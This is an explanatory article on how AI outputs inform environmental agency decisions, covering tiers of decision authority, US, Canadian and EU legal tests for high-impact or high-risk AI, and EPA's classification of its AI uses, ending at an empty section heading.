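# AI That Supports Environmental Decisions: Where Advice Ends and What Agencies Owe

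## What is decision-support AI in an environmental agency?

Decision-support AI is software whose output helps inform an official decision made by a person. In an environmental agency, the output may be a score for each factory on an inspection list, a map of land likely to flood, or a draft report on a gas leak. An official considers it along with the other information on file and makes the decision under their own authority. The agency is accountable for that decision.

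Agencies turn to such systems largely because they hold more data than their staff can review. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025), a toolkit for public-sector staff, gives the example of Romania, which issues more than 400,000 timber transport permits a month. Each permit requires four photographs of the load, so the country's 200 reviewers faced 1.6 million photographs a month, or 8,000 each. An AI system now goes through a month's photographs and documents in three days.

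### What an agency decides

Environmental agencies, from national ministries to regional inspectorates, make a few main kinds of decisions. A permit allows an operator to do something the law otherwise restricts, such as discharging into a river, and sets conditions on it. Inspection decisions determine which sites a limited number of inspectors visit, and impose nothing on a site beyond the visit. Enforcement starts with warnings and can end in penalties or closure. A risk zone applies to land and can restrict building on it for decades, whoever owns it. A chemical approval determines whether a company may sell a substance and for which uses. Rules, such as emission standards, bind a whole class of people or firms.

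One agency often makes several of these decisions about the same site. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes the regional service that supervises Tata Steel's coke plants at IJmuiden in the Netherlands. Such services grant permits, check compliance, and make enforcement decisions that have to withstand objection and appeal. The two plants have been under enhanced supervision since June 2023, after permit compliance declined, unusual incidents increased, and the operator received a third penalty payment order.

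Prediction helps more with some of these decisions than with others. Where to send inspectors depends largely on where the violations are, and a model can be right or wrong about that. Dividing water among farms, factories and households in a dry year is resource planning, which Orenstein calls a values-driven decision with no single correct answer. A better forecast of the river's flow improves the evidence, but the agency still has to decide how much water each group gets.

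### From a satellite image to a finding of violation

A field trial in Wisconsin shows the steps between a model's output and a legal act. The state restricts manure spreading in winter, when frozen ground and the lack of growing crops make the waste more likely to run off into water. In February and March 2023, its Department of Natural Resources tested a model that detects spreading in satellite images. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) describe the trial step by step in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*.

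The data were near-daily colour images, at three metres per pixel, of the land around large livestock farms with state permits. For the training set, at least two people examined each image from three earlier winters and drew boxes around suspected spreading, marking 1,813 instances in all. The model draws its own boxes on new images and gives each box a confidence score, which reflects how strongly the patch resembles the labelled examples and does not indicate whether anyone broke the law.

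A filter then kept only the detections that scored above 0.5 and lay on a field where a large farm had permission to spread manure at other times of year. Staff at the department's central office reviewed these and kept those they thought were more likely than not to be manure, rejecting things such as vegetation and buildings. They passed the rest to regional specialists, who handled each one as they would a citizen's complaint. The specialists visited sites and contacted farms and field owners to find out whether there was manure on the field and, if so, whether the spreading was illegal.

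The image does not contain the facts needed to answer that last question. In those two months the state generally bans spreading liquid manure on any field and solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground, but the department can approve emergency exceptions. The ban covers only farms with at least 1,000 animal units, a measure of herd size, so smaller farms may still spread legally in those months. Spreading on 31 January is legal for farms of any size. A correct detection therefore does not always mean a violation, and only the specialist's finding has legal meaning for the farm.

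People shape the outcome at every step, but few of them can correct a mistake. The labellers influenced what the model would recognise, and whoever set the cut-off at 0.5 determined how much staff would see. The desk staff and the specialists can override the model, which means departing from its output in a particular case, but only to throw out a false detection. They never see a field that scored 0.4, and nobody at the department will think about it unless a neighbour complains. After a finding, it is up to the farm to dispute it.

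A second user in the same trial, an advocacy group called the Environmental Law and Policy Center, received detections from the same model runs through a different filter. It received the five highest-scoring detections within 25 kilometres of each of its 15 volunteers, whether or not they were on permitted fields. This ranking kept the group's workload fixed, but the minimum score for inclusion varied. The department used a score threshold, so its workload rose and fell with the number of high scores. The volunteers looked at the fields from public roads and recorded what they saw, but they had no power to follow up with a farm, so their use of the output led to no official decision.

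An output can also be a recommendation in words. Jurkevicius and Hsu built a prototype from public data, independently of the Dutch service. It takes the incidents that a coke plant must report, matches each one to air measurements, weather and residents' complaints, and retrieves the permit conditions that may apply. A language model then writes a report on each incident and, at the end of the period, a second report that recommends "Yes", "No" or "Inconclusive" on opening a formal investigation. They intended the system for screening and to support inspectors. It could hardly do more, because the monitors measure the air around the plants, while the permit limits emissions at the source. The reports can show that a plume plausibly reached residents, but an inspector would still have to find out whether a chimney exceeded its limit.

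### Four tiers of authority

The same model could produce a list that an inspector is free to ignore or run a program that sends out fines. *Governing Environmental Decisions in the Age of AI* (Ali and Tintawi, 2026), a policy review posted as a preprint on 4 March, names four tiers of environmental AI, ordered by how much authority the output carries. The review lists the tiers in a single sentence without defining them, but they are easy to describe by who makes the decision.

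An informational tool describes the environment and is not tied to any particular official decision. In one of Orenstein's examples, Japan's infrastructure ministry is setting up a system that traces shorelines in satellite and drone images and compares them over time to reveal erosion. Prefectures receive the results and may consider them when planning breakwaters, but no result is tied to a pending decision.

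Decision-support AI, the second tier, informs a decision that a person still makes. For example, Bangladesh's Department of the Environment has a tracker that finds illegal brick kilns in satellite data and estimates the pollution from each. Enforcement officers use it to choose which kilns to inspect first.

A decision-triggering system starts an official action without a person deciding each time. India's Central Water Commission works with Google on flood forecasts, and when a flood comes, the system automatically sends alerts to smartphones in the affected area. Officials decided in advance that a certain output would set off a warning.

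Under delegated authority, the fourth tier, the system itself makes the official decision. A program that grants or refuses permits on its own would be an example. Its output is the permit or refusal itself, whereas a trigger starts a process in which officials may still take part later.

Real systems can be hard to classify, usually because descriptions of the technology leave out whether an official reviews its results before they take effect. Romania's timber system is decision support on a very large scale if an official confirms each result, but it has delegated authority if a load that passes gets its permit without anyone looking. The number of photographs it can process doesn't settle which it is. The same question arises with flood maps. Ali and Tintawi imagine an agency that uses a model to classify coastal zones for flood-risk inspections, and they would have it first document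 whether the classifications are advisory or automatically become an inspection schedule.

Ali and Tintawi write, "Governance must attach to decision authority rather than to technical function alone." They reason that agencies turn uncertain model outputs into lasting administrative categories, such as flood zones, inspection priorities and permit thresholds, and that this conversion affects people and land even when the model works well. Accuracy testing alone is therefore not enough oversight. They would have obligations grow with each tier, and they propose an environmental algorithmic impact assessment for systems that inform decisions or do more.

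This seems right, but agencies would have to measure how far officials defer to a model, which is hard to do. A purchase contract records which model an agency bought, but deference is visible only in officials' daily work and can change while the software stays the same. Ali and Tintawi accept that advisory systems gain influence when staff rely on them repeatedly.

The tiers are also a proposal with little evidence to support them so far. The review is conceptual and draws on policy documents and standards from 2020 to 2025. It contains no case study, measurement, or test of whether two people would sort an agency's actual systems into the same tiers. *Algorithmic Sustainability* (2026), a companion preprint by the same pair dated 10 February, gives a fuller version of the scheme, with a table of typical uses and required safeguards for each tier. However, the preprint's running text describes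 only three levels and puts everything that triggers or constrains rights and duties in the top one.

*Governing Environmental Decisions with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the policy review as revised and retitled by 30 March. It keeps only a looser distinction, between systems that provide information to support human decisions and systems that shape priorities or guide action more directly. An inspection ranking fits both descriptions because it informs an officer and shapes priorities. The four tiers classify it better because they depend on whether a person decides the individual case.

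### Five technical types

The tiers don't describe how a system works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems on that basis into five types. It separates two types only where the technical difference matters for government, such as by affecting whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result.

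| Type | How it works | Environmental illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write the decision rules | A script that flags any discharge above the permit limit |
| Glass-box | The system learns its rules from data, and experts can still inspect them | A regression that scores facilities from past inspection records |
| Black-box | The system learns rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect | The neural network in Bangladesh's kiln tracker |
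| General-purpose | A developer trains the model for broad abilities, and users adapt it to a task | The language model in the Dutch prototype |
| Agentic | The system pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings | An assistant that plans and runs a data analysis |

General-purpose systems are a subset of black-box systems, and agentic systems are usually general-purpose models with tools attached. Some systems are close to the boundary between two types. For example, the Wisconsin detector is a black box with one narrow task, but the researchers made it by fine-tuning a ready-made object detector, which makes it somewhat closer to the general-purpose type.

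The type of system affects what anyone can check. An auditor can read the rules in a hand-coded system, although thousands of them may interact in ways no one can follow. In a glass-box regression, the auditor can see which variables raise a score. For a black box, the auditor has only indirect tests of its behaviour and approximate explanations after the fact. An agency that uses a general-purpose model usually has little control over the training data or design, which it depends on an outside company to provide. With agentic systems, staff have to monitor a process while it runs instead of checking one output at the end.

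None of this determines a system's tier. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. These outputs play the same role in the decision but raise different problems of explanation. A few lines of hand-written code could issue a fine whenever a sensor reading passes a limit, which would put one of the simplest technologies in the highest tier. Some of the most advanced systems have no official authority. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (2026) describes a project in which human researchers framed the questions and chose the group of contaminants to study, and an AI agent worked under their direction. This use is informational as long as no agency ties the results to a decision.

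Many systems also combine types, and the simplest component may determine the tier. In Wisconsin, a neural network produced the scores, but an ordinary filter selected which ones staff saw. If the department had added another hand-written rule that sent a warning letter for every detection above 0.9, the system would have moved from decision support to decision-triggering for those farms, even though the network and its errors would have been the same.

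## Which legal tests separate advice from decision?

The four tiers sort systems by whether a person decides the individual case, but the main legal tests in the United States, Canada and the European Union mostly use other criteria. Under the US policy, the Canadian directive and the EU's AI Act, a system can trigger extra duties even if an official makes every final decision. Human involvement matters more in EU data-protection law, which has a special rule for decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice extended that rule to some scores that other people act on.

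Meeting one of these tests usually adds duties rather than making a system illegal. In the US and Canada, and under the AI Act, these duties include testing, impact assessment and human oversight. The data-protection rule is stricter because it bans the decision unless an exception applies.

### The US test: a principal basis

The federal test comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic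 assets, including high-value property.

An agency therefore has to judge both how much weight the output carries and what the decision affects. If a toxicity model supplied one of the thirty studies in a chemical's file, its output would bear on human health but probably wouldn't be a principal basis for approving the chemical.

The memorandum's definitions don't include "principal basis". An output only has to be *a* principal basis, so one decision can have several, and an agency can't avoid the label just by pointing to other evidence in the file. But there is no threshold for how often staff must follow a model before its output counts, so two agencies could reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same inspection ranking.

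The Office of Management and Budget states that an AI use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. An official's signature on a permit therefore doesn't prove that the model used in the decision was only advisory.

The memorandum also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Most involve areas such as medical care, policing, immigration and federal employment, and none is specifically about environmental protection. The closest for an environmental agency is the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals. Two others cover safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and the design or testing of public infrastructure whose failure would endanger people, which could include a dam. A model that helps decide whether a pesticide is safe to use could come under the chemicals category, but one that ranks fields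 for manure inspections fits none of the categories.

The presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. A place on the list therefore settles what the decision affects, but not how heavily the decision relies on the AI. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact. But an official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the conclusion and the reasons for it.

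Two exclusions narrow the policy further. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only human-defined rules, so the policy does not cover a risk formula with hand-set weights, even if inspectors follow it closely. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

### Canada: any help with judgment

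The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a much lower threshold. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". Its definition of an automated decision system includes any technology that assists or replaces human decision-makers' judgment. The directive applies regardless of how much weight an official gives the output.

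Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system partially automates a decision when it "provides information to an officer" as part of the decision-making process, even if the officer makes the final decision. Scores, recommendations and summaries of a client's file are in scope, and so is even software that only matches data from several sources and presents the result.

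The directive applies only to decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and the assessment must be about a client. Clients can be individuals or businesses, so corporate permit holders are included. The guide's examples of administrative decisions include assessing permit applications and launching an investigation into an individual's conduct. The directive does not cover research, programme evaluation or systems that support policy decisions, although the guide encourages departments to comply voluntarily for these. A model that helped officials choose a national emission standard would therefore probably not be covered, even if the standard affected far more companies than any single permit.

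Canada also treats simple software differently from the US. Its directive doesn't cover a script that applies a clear legal limit without judgment, but it does cover a scoring formula that experienced inspectors wrote by hand, because the formula captures and automates their judgment. The directive also covers pilots if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. A department that ran the Wisconsin manure trial in Canada would therefore have had to consider the directive from the first detection it sent to a specialist.

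### The EU AI Act: a list of uses

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area count.

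The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main official reading of these rules. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. On the Commission's reading, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a listed use stays listed even when a human makes the decision.

The provider, usually the developer, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help the provider if the rest of the material promotes them. An agency that buys an ordinary system and changes its purpose to a high-risk one can take on the provider's obligations.

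Article 6(3) of the Act then allows providers to exempt some systems that are on the list. At least one of four conditions must hold. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of human work that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
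- perform a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

All four rest on the idea that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome. The Act's preamble explains this as having no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. This allows much less influence than the US test does, because an output could materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it.

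A ranking is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission considers that attaching a score or ranking to data goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and that making a specific recommendation or evaluating a case goes beyond preparation. Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a case could still be preparatory. Providers can't avoid this by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission's draft treats the parts as one system if their joint output materially influences an individual decision. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their reliability or behaviour.

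### Does the list reach environmental agencies?

Environmental management is not one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, which has no entry for environmental permits, inspection priorities, flood zones or chemical approvals. A system in this field is high-risk only if it also falls under a use listed for some other reason. In *Governing Environmental Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ali and Tintawi write that AI used by public bodies to manage the environment "may be classified as high risk", depending on its purpose and context. That is literally true, but it could easily mislead readers into thinking that environmental use is itself a ground for the classification.

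Water supply is the clearest case. Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate the water supply, which the European Commission reads as including drinking water and waste water. The draft gives the examples of an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Even these are high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity. A regulator that inspects a water company does not operate the supply, so its own ranking of treatment works would probably fall outside Annex III.

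Emergency response is another route. Annex III covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them, and the Commission's examples show where forecasting stops and dispatching starts:

- A system that identifies flood-prone regions or models the spread of a wildfire is outside the list, because it has no link to dispatching.
- A system that interprets flood or wildfire risk to help prepare decisions on where to place crews and equipment is on the list but exempt, provided that analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities.
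- A system that predicts a wildfire's path and either sends crews automatically or clearly recommends where staff should go is high-risk.

The Commission puts a "clear recommendation" in the same category as automatic dispatch, even though staff still make the decision. The distinction between "preparatory intelligence" and a "clear recommendation" will be hard to apply in a control room, where the same screen may show both.

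The law enforcement heading could also cover an environmental agency, but only for criminal work, because the Commission looks at the function a body is performing and excludes administrative tasks. For example, an inspectorate with both criminal and administrative powers would be covered if it used AI to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a prosecution for illegal dumping, but not if it used AI to choose sites for routine permit checks.

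The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, is further evidence that lawmakers saw permitting as generally outside the high-risk group. It gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools for "public permits or licences" as its example when discussing bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. According to the preamble, bias in such tools can restrict people's rights, and the amendment allows agencies to process sensitive personal data to look for that bias, under strict conditions. A preamble can't settle the classification of a particular system, but this one is consistent with the text of Annex III.

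The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system in service before its rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

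The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and some details may change. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The July amendment then revised the definition of a safety component to cover any component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The draft's examples focus more narrowly on systems that directly protect infrastructure, so its treatment of borderline water systems is less certain than the rest.

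### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the person explicitly consents, when a contract requires such a decision, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

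In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed the exception that the word "solely" appears to create when an agency has an official make the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

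The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would escape the rule by making no decision and the lender would be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

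This shifts attention from who signs the decision to how people use the output. The AI Act starts from the provider's written purpose, but under it, too, an individual evaluation does not count as mere preparation. Suppose a consultancy scored individual farmers for their risk of polluting a river, and an agency almost always withdrew permits from those with the worst scores. *SCHUFA* would give the farmers a strong argument that the score was the decision. Their case would be less direct if the agency ran the model itself, because the agency could then be asked to explain both the score and the withdrawal, which would narrow the gap that worried the Court.

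Most inspection rankings would probably fall outside the rule for a different reason. An inspector's visit doesn't usually change anyone's legal position, and it probably doesn't affect a person as much as losing a loan does. The rule would matter more where the same score also influenced a fine, a permit or a building restriction.

### One flood model in three configurations

Ali and Tintawi's *Governing Environmental Decisions in the Age of AI* describes a hypothetical coastal flood-inspection model that uses satellite data, hydrological records, the age of infrastructure and information about the exposed population. Three ways a national agency might use the model can show how the tests differ: (a) staff see the results as a map; (b) staff receive a ranked list of zones and choose where to go; or (c) the ranking fills the inspection schedule automatically. In each case, assume that the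 model has learned from data and that the zones contain both homes and businesses.

| Test | (a) Map | (b) Ranked list | (c) Automatic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier of authority | Informational if no particular decision depends on it | Decision support | Decision-triggering |
| US principal basis | Probably not high-impact | Depends on how closely staff follow the list | Probably high-impact because of the effect on safety |
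| Canada's directive | Outside as general background; inside if an officer uses it in a decision about a client | Inside if choosing a site is an administrative decision about a client | Inside on the same condition as the ranked list |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Article 6(3), if the use were on the list | Possibly exempt as preparatory | Probably not exempt | Not exempt |
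| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Does not apply | Probably does not apply, because a visit has too little effect | Probably does not apply, for the same reason |

The US test follows the tiers most closely, but the ranked list is hard to classify under it. If staff visited the top 20 zones every month in order, the agency would find it hard to argue that the ranking wasn't a principal basis for their choice. It would have a stronger argument if staff regularly skipped high-ranked zones because of local knowledge or recent complaints. The software would be the same in both situations, so the agency would need records of how staff used the list.

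In Canada, the difficult question is whether selecting a zone affects a client's rights, privileges or interests. How the output reaches staff hardly matters. The guide's examples include launching an investigation into an individual's conduct, which suggests that targeting a named business could qualify. A routine visit to a stretch of coast with many owners is further from that example. The guide tells departments to consult their lawyers when it is unclear whether a decision is administrative.

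The AI Act treats all three the same way, even though the automatic schedule takes the choice of site away from staff entirely. None of them is a listed use, so the exemptions in Article 6(3) are irrelevant. If the agency used the model to send rescue crews during a flood instead of inspectors before one, a general map would still be outside the list. But a clear recommendation on where to send crews would be high-risk, and so would automatic dispatch.

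Article 22 is unlikely to apply to any of the three as described. If the agency used a home's score to restrict rebuilding, the effect on the owner could be significant enough for Article 22. If officials worked from a ranked list, the question under *SCHUFA* would then be whether they drew strongly on the score. An automatic restriction would fall under the ordinary meaning of the rule.

### What the tests leave out

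All of these tests depend on a decision or an action, but a ranking also determines where an agency does not act. If the model wrongly puts a zone with a weak sea wall near the bottom of the list, no inspector visits and its residents receive no decision to challenge. The Office of Management and Budget's account of AI risks includes cases in which an application "silently declines to take an action", but the high-impact rules would apply only if an agency treated the omission as a decision or action with a significant effect.

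The tests also protect companies less, mainly in EU law. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a farmer who runs a business in their own name could invoke *SCHUFA*, but a limited company running an identical farm could not. Some of the uses in Annex III have the same limit. The European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons but excludes systems intended only to assess companies. In one of its examples, a customs system scores goods using information about the businesses involved, which the Commission does not regard as profiling. Scoring factories on their emissions looks similar. Many holders of environmental permits are companies, so the EU rules on profiling and automated decisions give them little protection. The North American instruments are broader. The US definition refers to the rights of an "individual or entity", and clients under the Canadian instrument include businesses.

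The tests cover the environment itself even less. The US list of interests includes human health, safety and strategic assets, but not ecosystems. A model that led an agency to approve draining a remote wetland might affect none of the listed interests, unless someone argued that the wetland was a strategic resource or that losing it would cause flooding. The EU likewise bases its high-risk classification on health, safety and fundamental rights.

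Canada's directive is a partial exception. Departments assign each system one of four impact levels, whose descriptions include the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem as well as people's rights, health and economic interests. They also reflect how long the harm lasts, from brief and reversible at level I to irreversible and perpetual at level IV. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. However, the directive covers only systems used for an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. A system used to assess a permit application for the wetland would be covered because there is an applicant, but a model that chose which wetlands the government would monitor might not be.

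The US memorandum covers only federal agencies, and Canada's directive covers only federal institutions, about 97 of them. Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources is a state agency, so the US federal test would not have applied to its manure detector. The AI Act does cover regional authorities, such as the Dutch service that supervises the IJmuiden coke plants, but its list of high-risk uses does not include advice on whether to open an administrative investigation into a company.

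## Do agencies keep to the line between advice and decision?

US federal agencies apply the "principal basis" test to their own systems and publish the results in a yearly inventory of AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) designs the inventory form and lists its fields in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The fields cover each system's purpose, data, outputs and safeguards, but not how often staff depart from the output, so a reader couldn't tell from the inventory whether staff had come to rely more heavily on a system.

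### How EPA classified its systems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first released its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026, and the newest spreadsheet on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page is dated 4 May. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig reviewed the April version in National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). They counted 82 items by EPA's numbering, not all of them public, and picked out the following seven.

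| Item | What the system does | Stage | EPA's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Ranks sites that generate large amounts of hazardous waste for inspection and enforcement | Deployed | High-impact |
| 43 | Checks documents, photographs, videos and leases for compliance with lead-paint rules | Pre-deployment | High-impact |
| 46 | Picks out segments and still images from surveillance video for special agents | Pilot | Presumed high-impact but not determined to be |
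| 57 | Summarises public comments and drafts replies | Pilot | Not high-impact |
| 66 | Finds substantive material in comments on proposed rules | Pre-deployment | Not high-impact |
| 60 | Extracts data from pesticide registration documents | Pre-deployment | Not high-impact |
| 76 | Ranks scientific literature for reviews of air-quality standards | Deployed | Not high-impact |

The hazardous-waste ranking is the only deployed system that EPA calls high-impact. It may have grown out of an enforcement-targeting model, listed in *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025), that was still a proof of concept in August 2024.

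EPA also intends to have AI draft enforcement actions for the lead-paint system, while staff make the final determination of compliance. EPA nevertheless classified the system as high-impact, which OMB's test allows.

EPA has most likely decided that the video tool is not high-impact, although the tool's label could be misread to mean that the decision is still pending. OMB's form has a separate answer for uses that are on the list of those presumed high-impact but that an agency has concluded are not. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's combined data, counts 110 of these across the government and lists only two high-impact systems at EPA.

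The visible changes since May are in wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI". EPA's *Data* page, updated on 25 November, now announces an "SI Use Case Inventory" but mentions no change to any classification. EPA's *Super Intelligence Compliance Plan & Strategy* page still links to the plan from October 2025.

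### Why another count gave 103 uses

In July 2025, before that year's inventory came out, the news article *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* (Borst, 2025) reported a larger number. EPA's internal inventory held 103 uses, up from the 17 the agency had reported in December 2024. These were systems EPA had "implemented, designed or conceptualized". EPA's strategy encourages staff to submit ideas to the internal inventory, so the list can include tools that nobody has built. EPA was still considering whether to develop one entry, an "AI Chemist Assistant" for finding information on chemicals under review, when *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) described it that August.

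The public register based on OMB's data shows only 29 reported uses for EPA and marks three as withheld. OMB exempts most research uses and lets agencies withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure. These rules could explain much of the difference, although the totals don't show how many uses were left out under each rule. The 82 items include pilots, plans and retired systems, so neither 82 nor 103 is a count of systems in operation.

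OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including first drafts of documents and summaries of long reports. If an EPA scientist asks a commercial chatbot to summarise a toxicity study, and the summary influences a decision on a chemical, the agency can cover that use in a general entry about summaries. It need not list the use separately unless someone determines that it is high-impact.

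### The uses EPA left outside the category

EPA says it left out the comment tool, item 57, because the tool's output is not the "principal basis" for decisions. The argument has some merit, and OMB's memorandum can be read to allow it. An official is responsible for the reply, and the decision is supposed to rest on the comments, the law and the evidence. According to Borst, EPA's policy also forbids staff from relying on AI-generated answers without thorough verification.

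The case against EPA's reading is that a model can influence a decision by keeping studies out of staff's view. Suppose a search for studies on an air pollutant returns 10,000 papers and the team has time to read 1,500. If a model ranks an important study 6,000th, it goes unread without anyone deciding to reject it. The team would cite the 1,500 papers as the basis for the standard and could truthfully say that the ranking was not one of their reasons, even though it determined which reasons were available to them.

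Using software to sort comments has the same problem. US agencies have to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a comment that the software does not flag as substantive may get no response. Checking the output helps less here than with a drafted reply. A reviewer can check a draft's statements against the comments it cites, but finding a comment the software missed means reading all of them, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

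The Office of Management and Budget recognises in its general account of risk that AI can cause harm even when it "merely informs" a decision, or when officials don't know how much it influenced them. But this doesn't widen the definition of high-impact AI. Two researchers interviewed for FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* criticised the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

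Friedler's question is close to the Canadian test and would cover all four of the EPA uses. It would also cover many search tools of little consequence, which agencies would then have to assess. A narrower change would be to ask whether the output determines what officials don't read. By that standard, EPA's position is reasonable for a drafted reply if an official has read the comments, but weak for the comment sorter and the literature ranking. For pesticide data extraction, it is somewhere in between, because staff can check each extracted number against the source but may not notice a result that the software missed.

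The Department of Veterans Affairs has classified similar technology differently, listing "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact (Government Executive, 2026). The higher classification may be justified, because a bad clinical summary can hurt a patient within hours. But that argument is about potential harm, whereas EPA's reason for excluding its comment tool is about how much weight the output carries.

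### Who classifies, and what they gain from a lower label

In *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Niki Maslin, EPA's chief AI officer, describes how the agency identifies high-impact uses of AI. Staff across EPA's offices and regions submit descriptions of their systems to an inventory, mainly through an online form. A governance board chaired by the Deputy Administrator and an AI subcommittee with technical, legal and programme expertise then review the entries. The subcommittee relies on the documentation already in the inventory and interviews the project's contact person if that isn't enough.

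The evidence therefore comes largely from the people who want to use the system. Whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision depends on how much staff rely on it, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to watch staff work with the output or to sample past decisions. Senior executives from the enforcement, chemical safety, air and water offices sit on the board. They know the work well, but their offices would have to carry out any extra duties.

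An agency that labels an AI system high-impact must meet requirements that don't apply to systems without the label. It must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and arrange human review and appeals where appropriate. If it can't meet the minimum requirements and has no waiver, it must stop using the system. The inventory form also has nine more fields on risk management for high-impact systems that are fully deployed.

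Deciding that a use isn't high-impact also takes less paperwork than asking for a waiver. A waiver requires a written risk assessment from the chief AI officer, a new certification every year and a public summary. Excluding a use that is on the presumed high-impact list requires written notice and a public summary, but deciding that a use isn't on the list requires neither. OMB requires an independent reviewer within the agency only for the impact assessment of a high-impact system, so a system wrongly labeled as not high-impact never reaches that reviewer.

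There are some checks on how agencies classify their systems. The chief AI officer can reclassify a system at any time, and OMB can ask an agency why it ruled out a presumed high-impact use. Inspectors general can also review classifications. Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to improve its high-impact classifications. Outsiders have less information about EPA's high-impact tools because the agency has refused to release its impact assessments for them, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026).

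It is hard to tell how much the incentive affects classifications. FedScoop found that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label. The agencies could have been avoiding the new duties, or the deadline could have prompted a careful review. NASA, for example, told FedScoop that it had initially identified three potentially high-impact uses and found after assessment that they didn't meet the criteria.

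The share of systems with the label also varies widely among agencies. Veterans Affairs applied it to 215 of 367 reported uses, the Department of Health and Human Services to 2 of 447, and EPA to 2 of 29. The gap between the two health-related departments is large enough to suggest that they are reading the test differently, even allowing for the difference between treating patients and health research.

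### How advice gains force

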